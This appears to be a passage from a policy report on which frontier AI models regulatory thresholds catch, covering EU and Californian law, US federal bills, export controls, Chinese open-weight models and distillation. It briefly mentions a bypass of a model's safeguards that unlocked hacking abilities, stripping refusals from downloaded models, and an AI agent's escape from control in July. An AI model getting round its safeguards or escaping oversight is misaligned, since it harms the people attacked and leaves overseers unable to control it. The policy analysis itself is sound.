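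The estimate would have to allow for how Anthropic chose the members. They were mostly large organisations with good security teams, which would probably have fixed more flaws than others anyway. Comparing how quickly the same developers fixed flaws in earlier years would remove some of that bias. The experiment would measure how much early access helped defenders, but not what attackers would have done with the model in April.

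## Which models a regulatory threshold catches as capabilities spread

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview by its own choice. A government that wanted to require similar care from every developer would have to define which models the requirement covers, and the definition would have to stay useful as other developers caught up. Lawmakers have four main kinds of test to choose from:

- A fixed compute threshold covers every model that took more than a stated amount of compute to train.
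- A comparison with the current best covers models about as capable as the most advanced ones of the day.
- A capability test covers every model that reaches a stated capability level.
- A developer-size test covers companies whose revenue or spending exceeds a stated amount.

### Coverage rules in Europe and the United States

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must look for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

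Under the EU AI Act, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced current models. Regulators can't easily make that comparison for every model, so the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP qualifies. A developer can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as having systemic risk, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel, and it can change the threshold as training becomes more efficient.

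California's SB 53 sets thresholds for both compute and developer size (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Anyone who uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a general-purpose model is a "frontier developer". Frontier developers must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

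According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill's backers narrowed it to address opponents' concerns. They excluded models below the compute threshold, raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers.

New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that both states use revenue only to identify the large developers.

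The United States has no federal law of this kind. Roll Call reported in June 2026 that President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. The administration also intervened case by case. That month it imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5, and the public lost access to the model for 18 days.

Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* called Fable 5 a "Mythos-class" model. The label groups models by what they can do, but nobody could use it as a consistent test without a stated task and score. The executive order set an August deadline for standard benchmarks of security risk, which could supply both.

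### Following one capability for three years

Suppose the first model at a dangerous capability level takes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The compute needed to match it then falls tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, and a better model takes the lead every six months. The table follows new models that use only as much compute as they need to reach the level:

| Months after the first model | Compute needed | Above 10²⁶? | Above 10²⁵? | Level with the current best? | Reaches the capability level? |
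|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 9.5 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 12 | 3 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 18 | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | No | No | No | Yes |
| 36 | 3 × 10²³ | No | No | No | Yes |

California's threshold stops covering such models within six months, about when an open-weight follower would arrive. Europe's covers them for about a year longer. If the compute needed fell only threefold a year, as the older estimate suggests, California's threshold would cover them for about 12 months and Europe's for about 37. Developers who used more compute than necessary would also stay covered for longer.

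Comparing a model with the current best misses models that only match the previous best. In August, GLM-5.3 roughly equalled Mythos Preview at building exploits, but Anthropic had already released the stronger Mythos 5 in June. The Commission could reduce this problem by counting slightly older models among "the most advanced", but it would then have to decide how much older.

A developer-size test measures the company instead of the model. A start-up whose revenue began at $100 million and doubled every year would pass $500 million after about 2.3 years. By then it could reach the original capability level with 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so it might be large enough for California's heavier duties without having trained any model that the law covers.

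### Three models under the four tests

Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 and a hypothetical small distilled model show how the tests work. The distilled model has 32 billion parameters and learned to build exploits from GLM-5.3's answers.

The exact compute used to train Mythos Preview is not public. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a leading model from April 2026 almost certainly took more than 10²⁵. It is a little less certain that Mythos Preview exceeded California's threshold of 10²⁶, because GPT-5 matched Grok 4 with roughly a fifth of the compute, or about 10²⁶ FLOP.

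There is enough information to make a rough estimate of GLM-5.3's training compute. Z.ai reported that GLM-5, an earlier model of about the same size, uses about 40 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six gives about 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If GLM-5.3 began with a general training run of that size, its post-training would have to use nearly half as much compute as that run to reach Europe's threshold, and almost 14 times as much to reach California's.

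Both laws count post-training, but it can greatly improve a model without adding enough compute to take it over the threshold.

The distilled model's training compute can be estimated from one of DeepSeek's distilled versions of R1, which was built on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Alibaba had trained that Qwen model on about 18 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Distillation with 4 billion tokens would add less than 10²¹ FLOP. The EU also counts compute used to generate training data, but a teacher like GLM-5.3 could generate those 4 billion tokens with less than 10²¹ FLOP.

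| Test | Mythos Preview | GLM-5.3 | Small distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁵ FLOP (EU) | Almost certainly covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| More than 10²⁶ FLOP (California) | Probably covered | Almost certainly not covered | Not covered |
| Level with the best model at its release | Covered | Doubtful, since Mythos 5 was better | Not covered |
| Builds exploits about as well as Mythos Preview | Covered | Covered | Covered if distillation worked well enough |
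| Developer's revenue above $500 million | Covered | Probably not covered | Depends on who trained it |

Z.ai reported revenue of about 312 million yuan for 2024, or roughly $43 million. Its revenue would have had to grow more than elevenfold in 2025 to pass California's threshold.

Only the capability test covers all three, and whether it does depends on the task. If the test were a long simulated attack instead of exploit building, it would still cover Mythos Preview but might miss GLM-5.3.

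### Who answers for an altered copy

Someone who downloads an open-weight model and removes its refusals creates a more dangerous model with very little compute. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. On the most natural reading, this excludes a person who downloads a covered model and retrains it with little compute, even if the result is as capable as the original.

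European guidance has a similar gap. The Commission generally treats someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For a model like GLM-5.3, that threshold would be over 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far more than anyone needs to train away refusals.

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, listed in AGORA, included a separate test for models made by fine-tuning a covered model. The fine-tuning had to exceed a compute threshold set by a state agency and cost more than $10 million. The test would have applied to a company doing extensive post-training, but not necessarily to the attacker in OpenAI's worst-case study, who had a computing budget of a million dollars or more. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

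### The defence of first-instance rules

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), but only as a first filter. They think compute should identify which models to examine more closely, and evaluations should then determine what safeguards those models need. A threshold may miss dangerous models that took less compute and catch harmless ones that took more.

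Compute has practical advantages as a regulatory threshold. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders can check it against records of chips and spending. Capability tests can't be run until there is a model. This difference in timing matters most for accidents before release, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

Covering the first model also produces information others can use. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they deploy a new frontier model. If an assessment found that the model could build working exploits, a hospital would know that open-weight models might be able to do the same within months, and later developers would know what to test for. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a growing consensus around rules that require developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, despite governments'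 wider turn against AI regulation.

Supporters also point out that few companies have to comply. The California legislature said it wanted to alert the public to risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Having fewer companies to oversee also makes enforcement easier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) estimates that there are about five frontier laboratories and suggests that the government could assess their models itself. It warns that a requirement to test before release works only to the extent that the testing agency has the staff and tools to keep up.

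However, the information is useful only if the law covers the right incidents. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury or fits another of the law's categories. An escape like the one in July, which hurt nobody, might go unreported even though a report could warn other developers. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a June 2026 federal draft did not require actual harm.

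### Sara Hooker's criticism and the moving frontier

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too unstable for a fixed threshold. One of her examples is Meta's Llama 3 8B, which outperformed the much larger Falcon 180B, released a year earlier. By the usual formula, the Llama model took about a fifth of the training compute. Hooker adds that developers can improve a model through better data, distillation, tools, or more compute while it answers, and that a count of training compute misses much of this.

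Her criticism applies more strongly to followers than to first models, because followers usually need less compute to reach the same capability.

Newsom made a similar argument when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. He signed SB 53 a year later even though it also relies on a compute threshold. Part of the difference is that SB 53 mainly requires developers to disclose what they do. The legislature also acknowledged in the law that models "behind the frontier" may one day pose catastrophic risks and that further legislation may then be necessary.

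Updating the threshold won't necessarily bring the cheaper models that follow under the law. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, with its first report due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. But the law directs the department to keep the definition of a frontier model focused on models at the frontier. As leading training runs grow, that instruction is a reason to raise the threshold, which would leave the cheaper models even further below it.

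A threshold set relative to the current best model has the same weakness. A model becomes less dangerous when hospitals replace old equipment or DNA suppliers start screening orders, and neither happens just because another company releases a better model. A rule that stops covering last year's models makes sense only if society has adapted to them by then. In the worked example of misuse, attackers achieved 94% of their successes after the first six months, when this kind of rule might no longer cover a new model at the original level of capability.

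Under SB 53, the developer of a covered follower could not dismiss a dangerous answer by showing that an earlier model gives it too. The law excludes the risk from information that people can already find elsewhere, but only if the other source is not a foundation model. It does not cover followers trained with too little compute to meet its threshold.

### Lower thresholds and screening tests

Lawmakers could keep lowering the threshold as it takes less compute to train a model with the same capability. Under the assumptions in the three-year table, they would have to lower it to 3 × 10²³ FLOP by the end of the third year, about what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Many organisations had already passed that level by 2024, mostly with harmless models, so the law would burden many developers to find a few dangerous followers.

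A fixed threshold covers more models each year. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will exceed 10²⁶. A rule for models within a factor of ten of the largest training run would cover only 14 to 16 new models a year. That rule would be much easier to administer, but only because it would stop covering older levels of capability.

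In October 2026, a dispute arose over the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He was probably right that many more companies would pass the threshold over time, since training compute has been growing quickly. Whether this would harm start-ups depends on what the law would require them to do.

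Safety advocates criticized the same draft as too weak. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. Anthropic said it would revise the bill, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. A low threshold can therefore cover many of the cheaper models that follow but do little to reduce their risk.

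A better reply to Hooker is to use a low compute threshold only to decide which models get a short screening test. Only developers whose models showed a dangerous capability would then have further, heavier duties. This extends Heim and Koessler's idea of a first filter to the cheaper models that follow. The computing need not cost much, since Japan's AI Safety Institute spent about $679 on its full run of ExploitBench for GLM-5.3.

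Running the test well is harder, as the institute's misleading first score for GLM-5.3 showed. Developers would have an incentive to accept low scores without looking for mistakes in the setup. A screening test would also come after training, so it would address the risk from releasing a model better than the risk from creating it. For an open-weight model, the test would have to come before the developer publishes the weights.

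California may adopt broader rules. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presented recommendations for state safety standards that "all AI companies must follow", with independent testing during training, development and deployment. Read literally, this would include developers of small follower models. The recommendations are not law, but governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (Newsroom America, 2026).

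California also faces choices in carrying out its existing law, SB 53. One of them, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is which companies to cover.

### What the federal bills would do about followers

Congress had three major frontier AI bills before it in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Each bill would directly affect a cheaper model that follows the first only if its definition of an advanced or frontier model included it.

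The FRONTIER Act began with the clearest focus on leading companies. When its sponsors introduced it in July, they described duties that increased with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Scott Franklin praised it for focusing on "the handful of companies" building the most advanced models. An earlier draft had exempted any developer with $50 million or less in revenue. Z.ai earned less than that in 2024.

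Representative Lori Trahan's revised version of FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards. Its audits and incident reports could still help people prepare for the cheaper models that follow by showing what the leading models can do. But developers of cheaper models that fell outside the definition would not have to produce such reports.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This requirement suits open-weight models best, because a regulator can't prevent copying after the weights are released. But it would achieve little if the definition of an advanced model covered only those at the frontier. A regulator might stop one company from publishing the weights of the best model, then have no power over an equivalent that another company trained more cheaply six months later.

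The SAFE AI Act would give the government the most direct role inside AI companies. Government evaluators would work there and test models before staff or customers could use them. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's models improve. These powers would address accidents and the race for a strategic advantage, the dangers where the first model matters most. They could also delay followers by slowing the models other developers learn from.

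SAFE would make developers liable when their models act against third parties in ways no one intended, such as when an escaped agent damages another company's systems. It would be less relevant to the usual danger from a follower model, which is a criminal deliberately using a downloaded copy for an attack.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) outlines a law that its sponsors say will adapt as technology changes. Most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force, about three times as long as open-weight models have recently lagged behind the frontier. The government would get emergency powers to halt dangerous models almost immediately. An emergency order could shut down a closed service or stop an American company from hosting an open-weight model, but it could not stop people from running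 copies they had already downloaded.

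## Developers outside the regulating country

Three Chinese companies, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, make most of the leading open-weight models. Lawmakers in Washington, Sacramento or Brussels can write laws that apply to them, but a developer with no office in those places can still publish a model that people there can download. Most Chinese AI laboratories publish their models' weights, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026). By March 2026, Hugging Face hosted over 100,000 altered versions of Alibaba's Qwen models.

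The user and the developer of a model often have no dealings with each other. Two committees of the US House of Representatives spent seven months investigating how American companies use Chinese models. Airbnb and DoorDash told them that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb runs its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, where they help with about 80,000 customer exchanges a day. A government therefore could not cut Alibaba off from this business by cancelling a contract or blocking payments.

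The harm can also fall on a country with no authority over the developer. Hackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites public reports that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China, powered by a DeepSeek model. If the reports are right, the closed-model companies' own records of misuse could not have included a case like this. Duties that applied only to the leading American developers would not have covered the model.

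### What Europe and the United States can do

The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. A foreign developer normally has to appoint a representative in the EU, but the Act exempts free, open-source models unless they have systemic risk. GLM-5.2 came out under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and alter it. Given its size, training it probably took too little compute for the Act to presume systemic risk.

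The European Commission could still designate such a model as having systemic risk. It could then ask the developer to withdraw the model and, if the developer refused, fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For comparison, €15 million is more than a third of Z.ai's 2024 revenue. A developer that sells a paid service to Europeans therefore has a financial reason to comply, but the Commission would struggle to collect a fine from one that does no business in Europe. Withdrawing the model also would not remove the copies people already had.

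In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek how it handled Italians' personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, and the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, but people in Italy could still download the model's weights.

The main American tool is the Entity List, which bars anyone from supplying the foreign organisations on it with American technology without a licence. Z.ai has been on it since January 2025 under its former name, Zhipu. The listing limits what Z.ai can buy, but it has not stopped the company from releasing GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, or American companies from using the models it gives away. Tom's Hardware reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase runs GLM-5.2 and Kimi for its business and has cut its AI spending nearly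 in half.

DeepSeek and Moonshot have faced threats of the same treatment. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a panel of government agencies approved listing DeepSeek, but that the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and listings in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had listed no Chinese open-weight developer over distillation.

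Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes several other plans that officials considered in 2025, including a government warning against Chinese models and a rule that would have let American companies host them only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared that regulation would hold back innovation stopped all of these plans. The White House's August 2026 framework for testing new models is voluntary and excludes open models that are already public. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the AI lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

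### The June 2026 export order

The government acted much faster against a developer in its jurisdiction. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected defenders. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. According to News Times (2026), the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic three days later not to give any foreign national access to either one without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

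The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone.

| June 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
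| 12 June | The Commerce Department sends its order, and Anthropic shuts down both models |
| 13 June | Z.ai offers GLM-5.2 to its paying subscribers |
| 16 June | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.2's weights |
| 26 June | The department lets about 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the order, and Fable 5 returns the next day |

Officials gave several reasons for the export controls. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and an account in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* says the method gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. An official also accused Anthropic of dismissing the government's concerns, but a source close to the company denied this. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)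 reports that in the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models.

In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, another official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within weeks. But the restrictions on Fable 5 lasted only 18 days, and organisations take a median of 43 days to patch a flaw that attackers are already using.

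Anthropic replied that the bypass revealed nothing dangerous. Amazon's method had led Fable 5 to find several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tested could write the same demonstration. One was Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model that the order did not affect.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but four members of Congress from both parties had already asked the government for the same comparison. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether open-weight models in public use had similar abilities and whether the department had tested every model against one standard. They also questioned the department's legal authority. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later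 told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

Other critics objected that the order hurt defenders. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* reports that it affected organisations including the National Security Agency, which was using Mythos 5. The EU lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic had offered it. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out allies and their AI safety institutes does nothing to prepare the United States for a cross-border crisis.

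The government lifted the order after Anthropic trained a new filter, which blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models. The order therefore quickly changed the leading developer's behaviour.

The order had no such effect on Z.ai, which published GLM-5.2's weights four days later. Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* suggests that the company chose to launch on a Saturday, which is unusual, to take advantage of discontent with Anthropic. The model must have been nearly finished before anyone knew of the order.

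CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was only about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, so Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were still well ahead. An order restricting Anthropic alone could therefore keep attackers from getting abilities that only those two models had, for a few months. It could do little about the behaviour in Amazon's report, because anyone could already get the same result from a downloaded model.

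### Chip export controls

A government that can't control a foreign developer may still be able to control its supplies. American export rules aim to keep the most advanced AI chips from Chinese developers, so that each new model takes them longer to train.

In November 2026, the United States tried to close two gaps in these rules. Chinese companies had been able to use advanced chips remotely without importing them, and a rule of 16 November blocks that, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). A week later, the Commerce Department put the Singapore company Megaspeed and six others in Southeast Asia on the Entity List because of the risk that they would divert chips to forbidden users. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the department did not say they had done so.

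Some evidence suggests that losing access to chips would slow Chinese developers. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases but expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Epoch AI estimated in November that Huawei's site at Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest. This compares individual sites rather than countries, but Epoch AI adds that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia.

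When one company slows its releases, the lag before open-weight models reach a capability grows only a little. Suppose three developers, including Moonshot, each publish an open-weight model every six months, at independent times, and each one's next model would reach a given capability. The average wait for the first of the three is 1.5 months. If all three slowed to one release a year, the wait would be three months. If only Moonshot did, it would be 1.75 months, about a week longer. Chip controls therefore have to slow nearly every capable open-weight developer to give defenders much more time.

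Chinese developers are also learning to manage without American chips. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* reports that Z.ai purportedly trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Huawei chips. According to TechNode, DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Z.ai's claim would be stronger evidence than DeepSeek's if an outsider confirmed it, because training a model is harder than running one.

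Smuggling weakens the controls further. In April, the House committee on China accused the country of using "sophisticated smuggling networks" to get restricted chips (Pearson, 2026, *China Gets Restricted AI Chips Via Smuggling, House Panel Says*).

A shortage of chips may encourage open release. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese start-ups have trouble serving many users while training their next model. If they publish the weights, other companies can run the model on their own chips, and the developer still gets the attention it needs to attract investors and staff. Tighter chip controls could therefore delay the models that follow but give their developers another reason to publish the weights.

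### Action against distillation

If followers catch up by training on a leader's answers, a practice called distillation, a government can slow them by regulating the leader. A rule that required Anthropic or OpenAI to detect and block distillation would delay developers abroad, even though it would bind only companies within the country.

The Trump administration accepts authorised distillation to make smaller, cheaper models but treats large-scale distillation through fake accounts as theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is common in both countries.

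Developers have started to make it harder to copy their models' capabilities. In October, according to Zhou, Anthropic stopped users from altering the history of a conversation, a technique people had used to extract the model's step-by-step reasoning. Such measures take effect immediately and don't require the Chinese government's help. But a determined customer can spread its requests over many accounts. The operators that Anthropic linked to Alibaba gained access to Claude even though Anthropic does not sell its models in China.

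It is also unclear how long even a complete block on distillation would delay foreign developers. The House committees say that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities taken from American models. Epoch AI more cautiously estimates that distillation cuts the compute needed several-fold. Distillation may matter less for the most dangerous abilities, since Kimi K3 was much weaker at building exploits than at ordinary computer tasks.

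Sanctions after the fact are a weaker tool because a company may have already published its distilled model by the time investigators prove the copying. They could still deter the next attempt, but only if a developer values access to American chips, customers or investors more than the months it saves by copying.

### Hosting sites and cloud providers

Hugging Face is an American company, so the United States could order it to remove a Chinese model. That would stop some casual users. But anyone with a copy could post it on a site in another country, and Alibaba runs its own model-sharing site, ModelScope, in China.

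Most current American proposals concern businesses that use the models. The Treasury and the White House science office have discussed making companies such as Airbnb announce on their websites that they use Chinese AI, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the House committees want to ban Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

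These rules could reduce other risks, such as hidden flaws in the models or dependence on a foreign supplier. They would do little about misuse, because criminals do not seek federal contracts or disclose their suppliers. For example, banning Airbnb from using Qwen would not stop someone abroad from using the model to attack an American hospital.

The proposals would also be expensive for honest users. DeepSeek charges $0.87 per million output tokens for V4-Pro, while Anthropic charges $50 for Fable 5. DoorDash thought it might need six months to replace one Chinese model built into a larger system. Just Security reports that 179 AI companies asked the administration not to restrict Chinese open-weight models, and that OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined them. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a separate Just Security article, argues against both banning Chinese models and ignoring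 their risks, and recommends that the government collect better evidence first.

Rules requiring cloud providers to check their customers and look for signs of an attack are more promising, because few criminals own the servers that the largest models need. Some criminals would move to a provider in a country without such rules, and others would break into other people's accounts. But moving takes time and leaves traces, whereas downloading a file from another site takes almost no effort.

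### China's own rules

The Chinese government can stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, by law or by other means. Because officials allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, Webster infers that they did not see any of the three releases as an unacceptable risk. Open models have helped China by getting its technology used around the world and challenging the prices of American companies.

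In July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source and openness". Webster warns against reading too much into that line, because Xi also called for security, control and better safeguards against losing control of AI. Webster thinks a growing danger of cyberattacks on Chinese interests could lead to a ban, but he doubts that fear of dissidents will, since the state already monitors the internet closely.

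The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones. Nobody had decided whether the limits would take effect, and they might apply only to future models. Chinese legal experts had separately proposed a three-tier system in which developers would register basic open-source tools, submit more advanced ones to a security review, and keep the most sensitive models private or within China.

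In October, China said it would add 40 products in AI, biotechnology and solar power to a list that requires registration before export, according to Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies*. Registration is much milder than a ban, and voluntary restraint has been milder still. The main public example of such restraint is Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3.

If Beijing stopped open releases, it might do so to protect China's technology rather than other countries. Chinese state hackers could still use a model reserved for domestic use, but foreign defenders could no longer study it.

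A ban would not remove open-weight followers either, because other countries make them too. If every Chinese developer had kept its recent models private, the lag on Raschka's index in early December would have been only about 80 days longer, because Amazon's Ergo lagged by only that much more than the best Chinese model. The difference could be larger if American developers rely on what Chinese developers publish.

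### Agreements between states

An agreement between the United States and China could cover both the first models and most of the leading models that follow. For example, the two governments could agree to require developers to test a model for certain hacking abilities before publishing its weights, and to delay publication if they find them.

China and the United States each have some reason to want this. Chinese officials worry that Washington will use Mythos against China, American officials worry about Chinese open-weight models, and criminals in any country can attack both. The testing would not have to be elaborate, because other governments can run the same tests on an open-weight model as soon as it is released and find out whether the developer tested it honestly, although they could not recall the model if the developer had not.

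Checking closed models would be harder, because governments would have to either let foreigners examine their companies' most valuable systems or trust what foreign companies reported. Chatham House notes that the race between the United States and China makes agreement on safety difficult, despite promising signs of future talks, and that the Trump administration prefers bilateral deals to multilateral decisions. The G7 countries have discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to share the most capable American models, which would help allies defend themselves but would not bind Chinese developers.

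An agreement would also need other countries to join eventually, because as training gets cheaper, companies elsewhere will be able to build models that only American and Chinese companies can build today.

### Whether slowing the leader buys time

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would slow the leading developers a little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he suggested that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

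Whether such a wait gives society more time depends on how followers catch up. Suppose the leading developer would reach a dangerous capability level in January and an open-weight follower in July. A three-month wait moves the leader to April:

| How followers catch up | Leader | Open-weight follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | January | July | 6 months |
| They work at their own pace | April | July | 3 months |
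| They depend on copying the leader | April | October | 6 months |

If followers work at their own pace, the leader's wait doesn't delay the open-weight model, and it halves the time defenders have to use the leader's model before attackers get an equivalent. If followers depend on copying the leader, the lag stays the same and the capability arrives three months later for everyone.

Real followers can do either, and will presumably choose whichever is faster. Let S be the number of months that copying saves them, and W the total number of months that the leader has waited over successive models. Then:

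delay to followers = the smaller of W and S

Once W is larger than S, each further month of waiting shortens the lag by a month.

Epoch AI's conclusion about distillation gives a rough idea of S. Suppose copying cuts the compute a follower needs to a third. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, a follower that could not copy would take about 5.7 months to make up the difference, or about 3.6 months if its budget also grew fourfold a year. Both are longer than 90 days, so a single 90-day wait would probably delay followers about as much as the leader. After the second or third wait, the total delay would exceed the time copying saves, and followers would begin to close the gap.

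For hacking, S could be much smaller. If the leader's filters already keep the most useful answers out of followers' training data, followers have little left to copy, and even one wait could shorten the lag. The result also depends on every leading developer waiting, because followers could otherwise copy one that didn't wait.

The wait may set the leader back by less than 60 to 90 days, because its staff could continue their research with older models. It could be worthwhile even if it shortened the lag, since it would give the company time to find out whether its strongest model is safe before relying on it for research. That matters for accidents and loss of control, where a large part of the danger comes from the first model.

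Chip controls could reduce how much of its lead an American developer loses by waiting. If Chinese developers released new models only once a year, as Moonshot expects it might, an American developer could wait 90 days and still keep much of its lead. But if they manage just as well with Huawei's chips, they will gain on an American leader that keeps waiting. They could eventually be the first to reach the next dangerous capability, and the law that imposed the wait would not apply to them.
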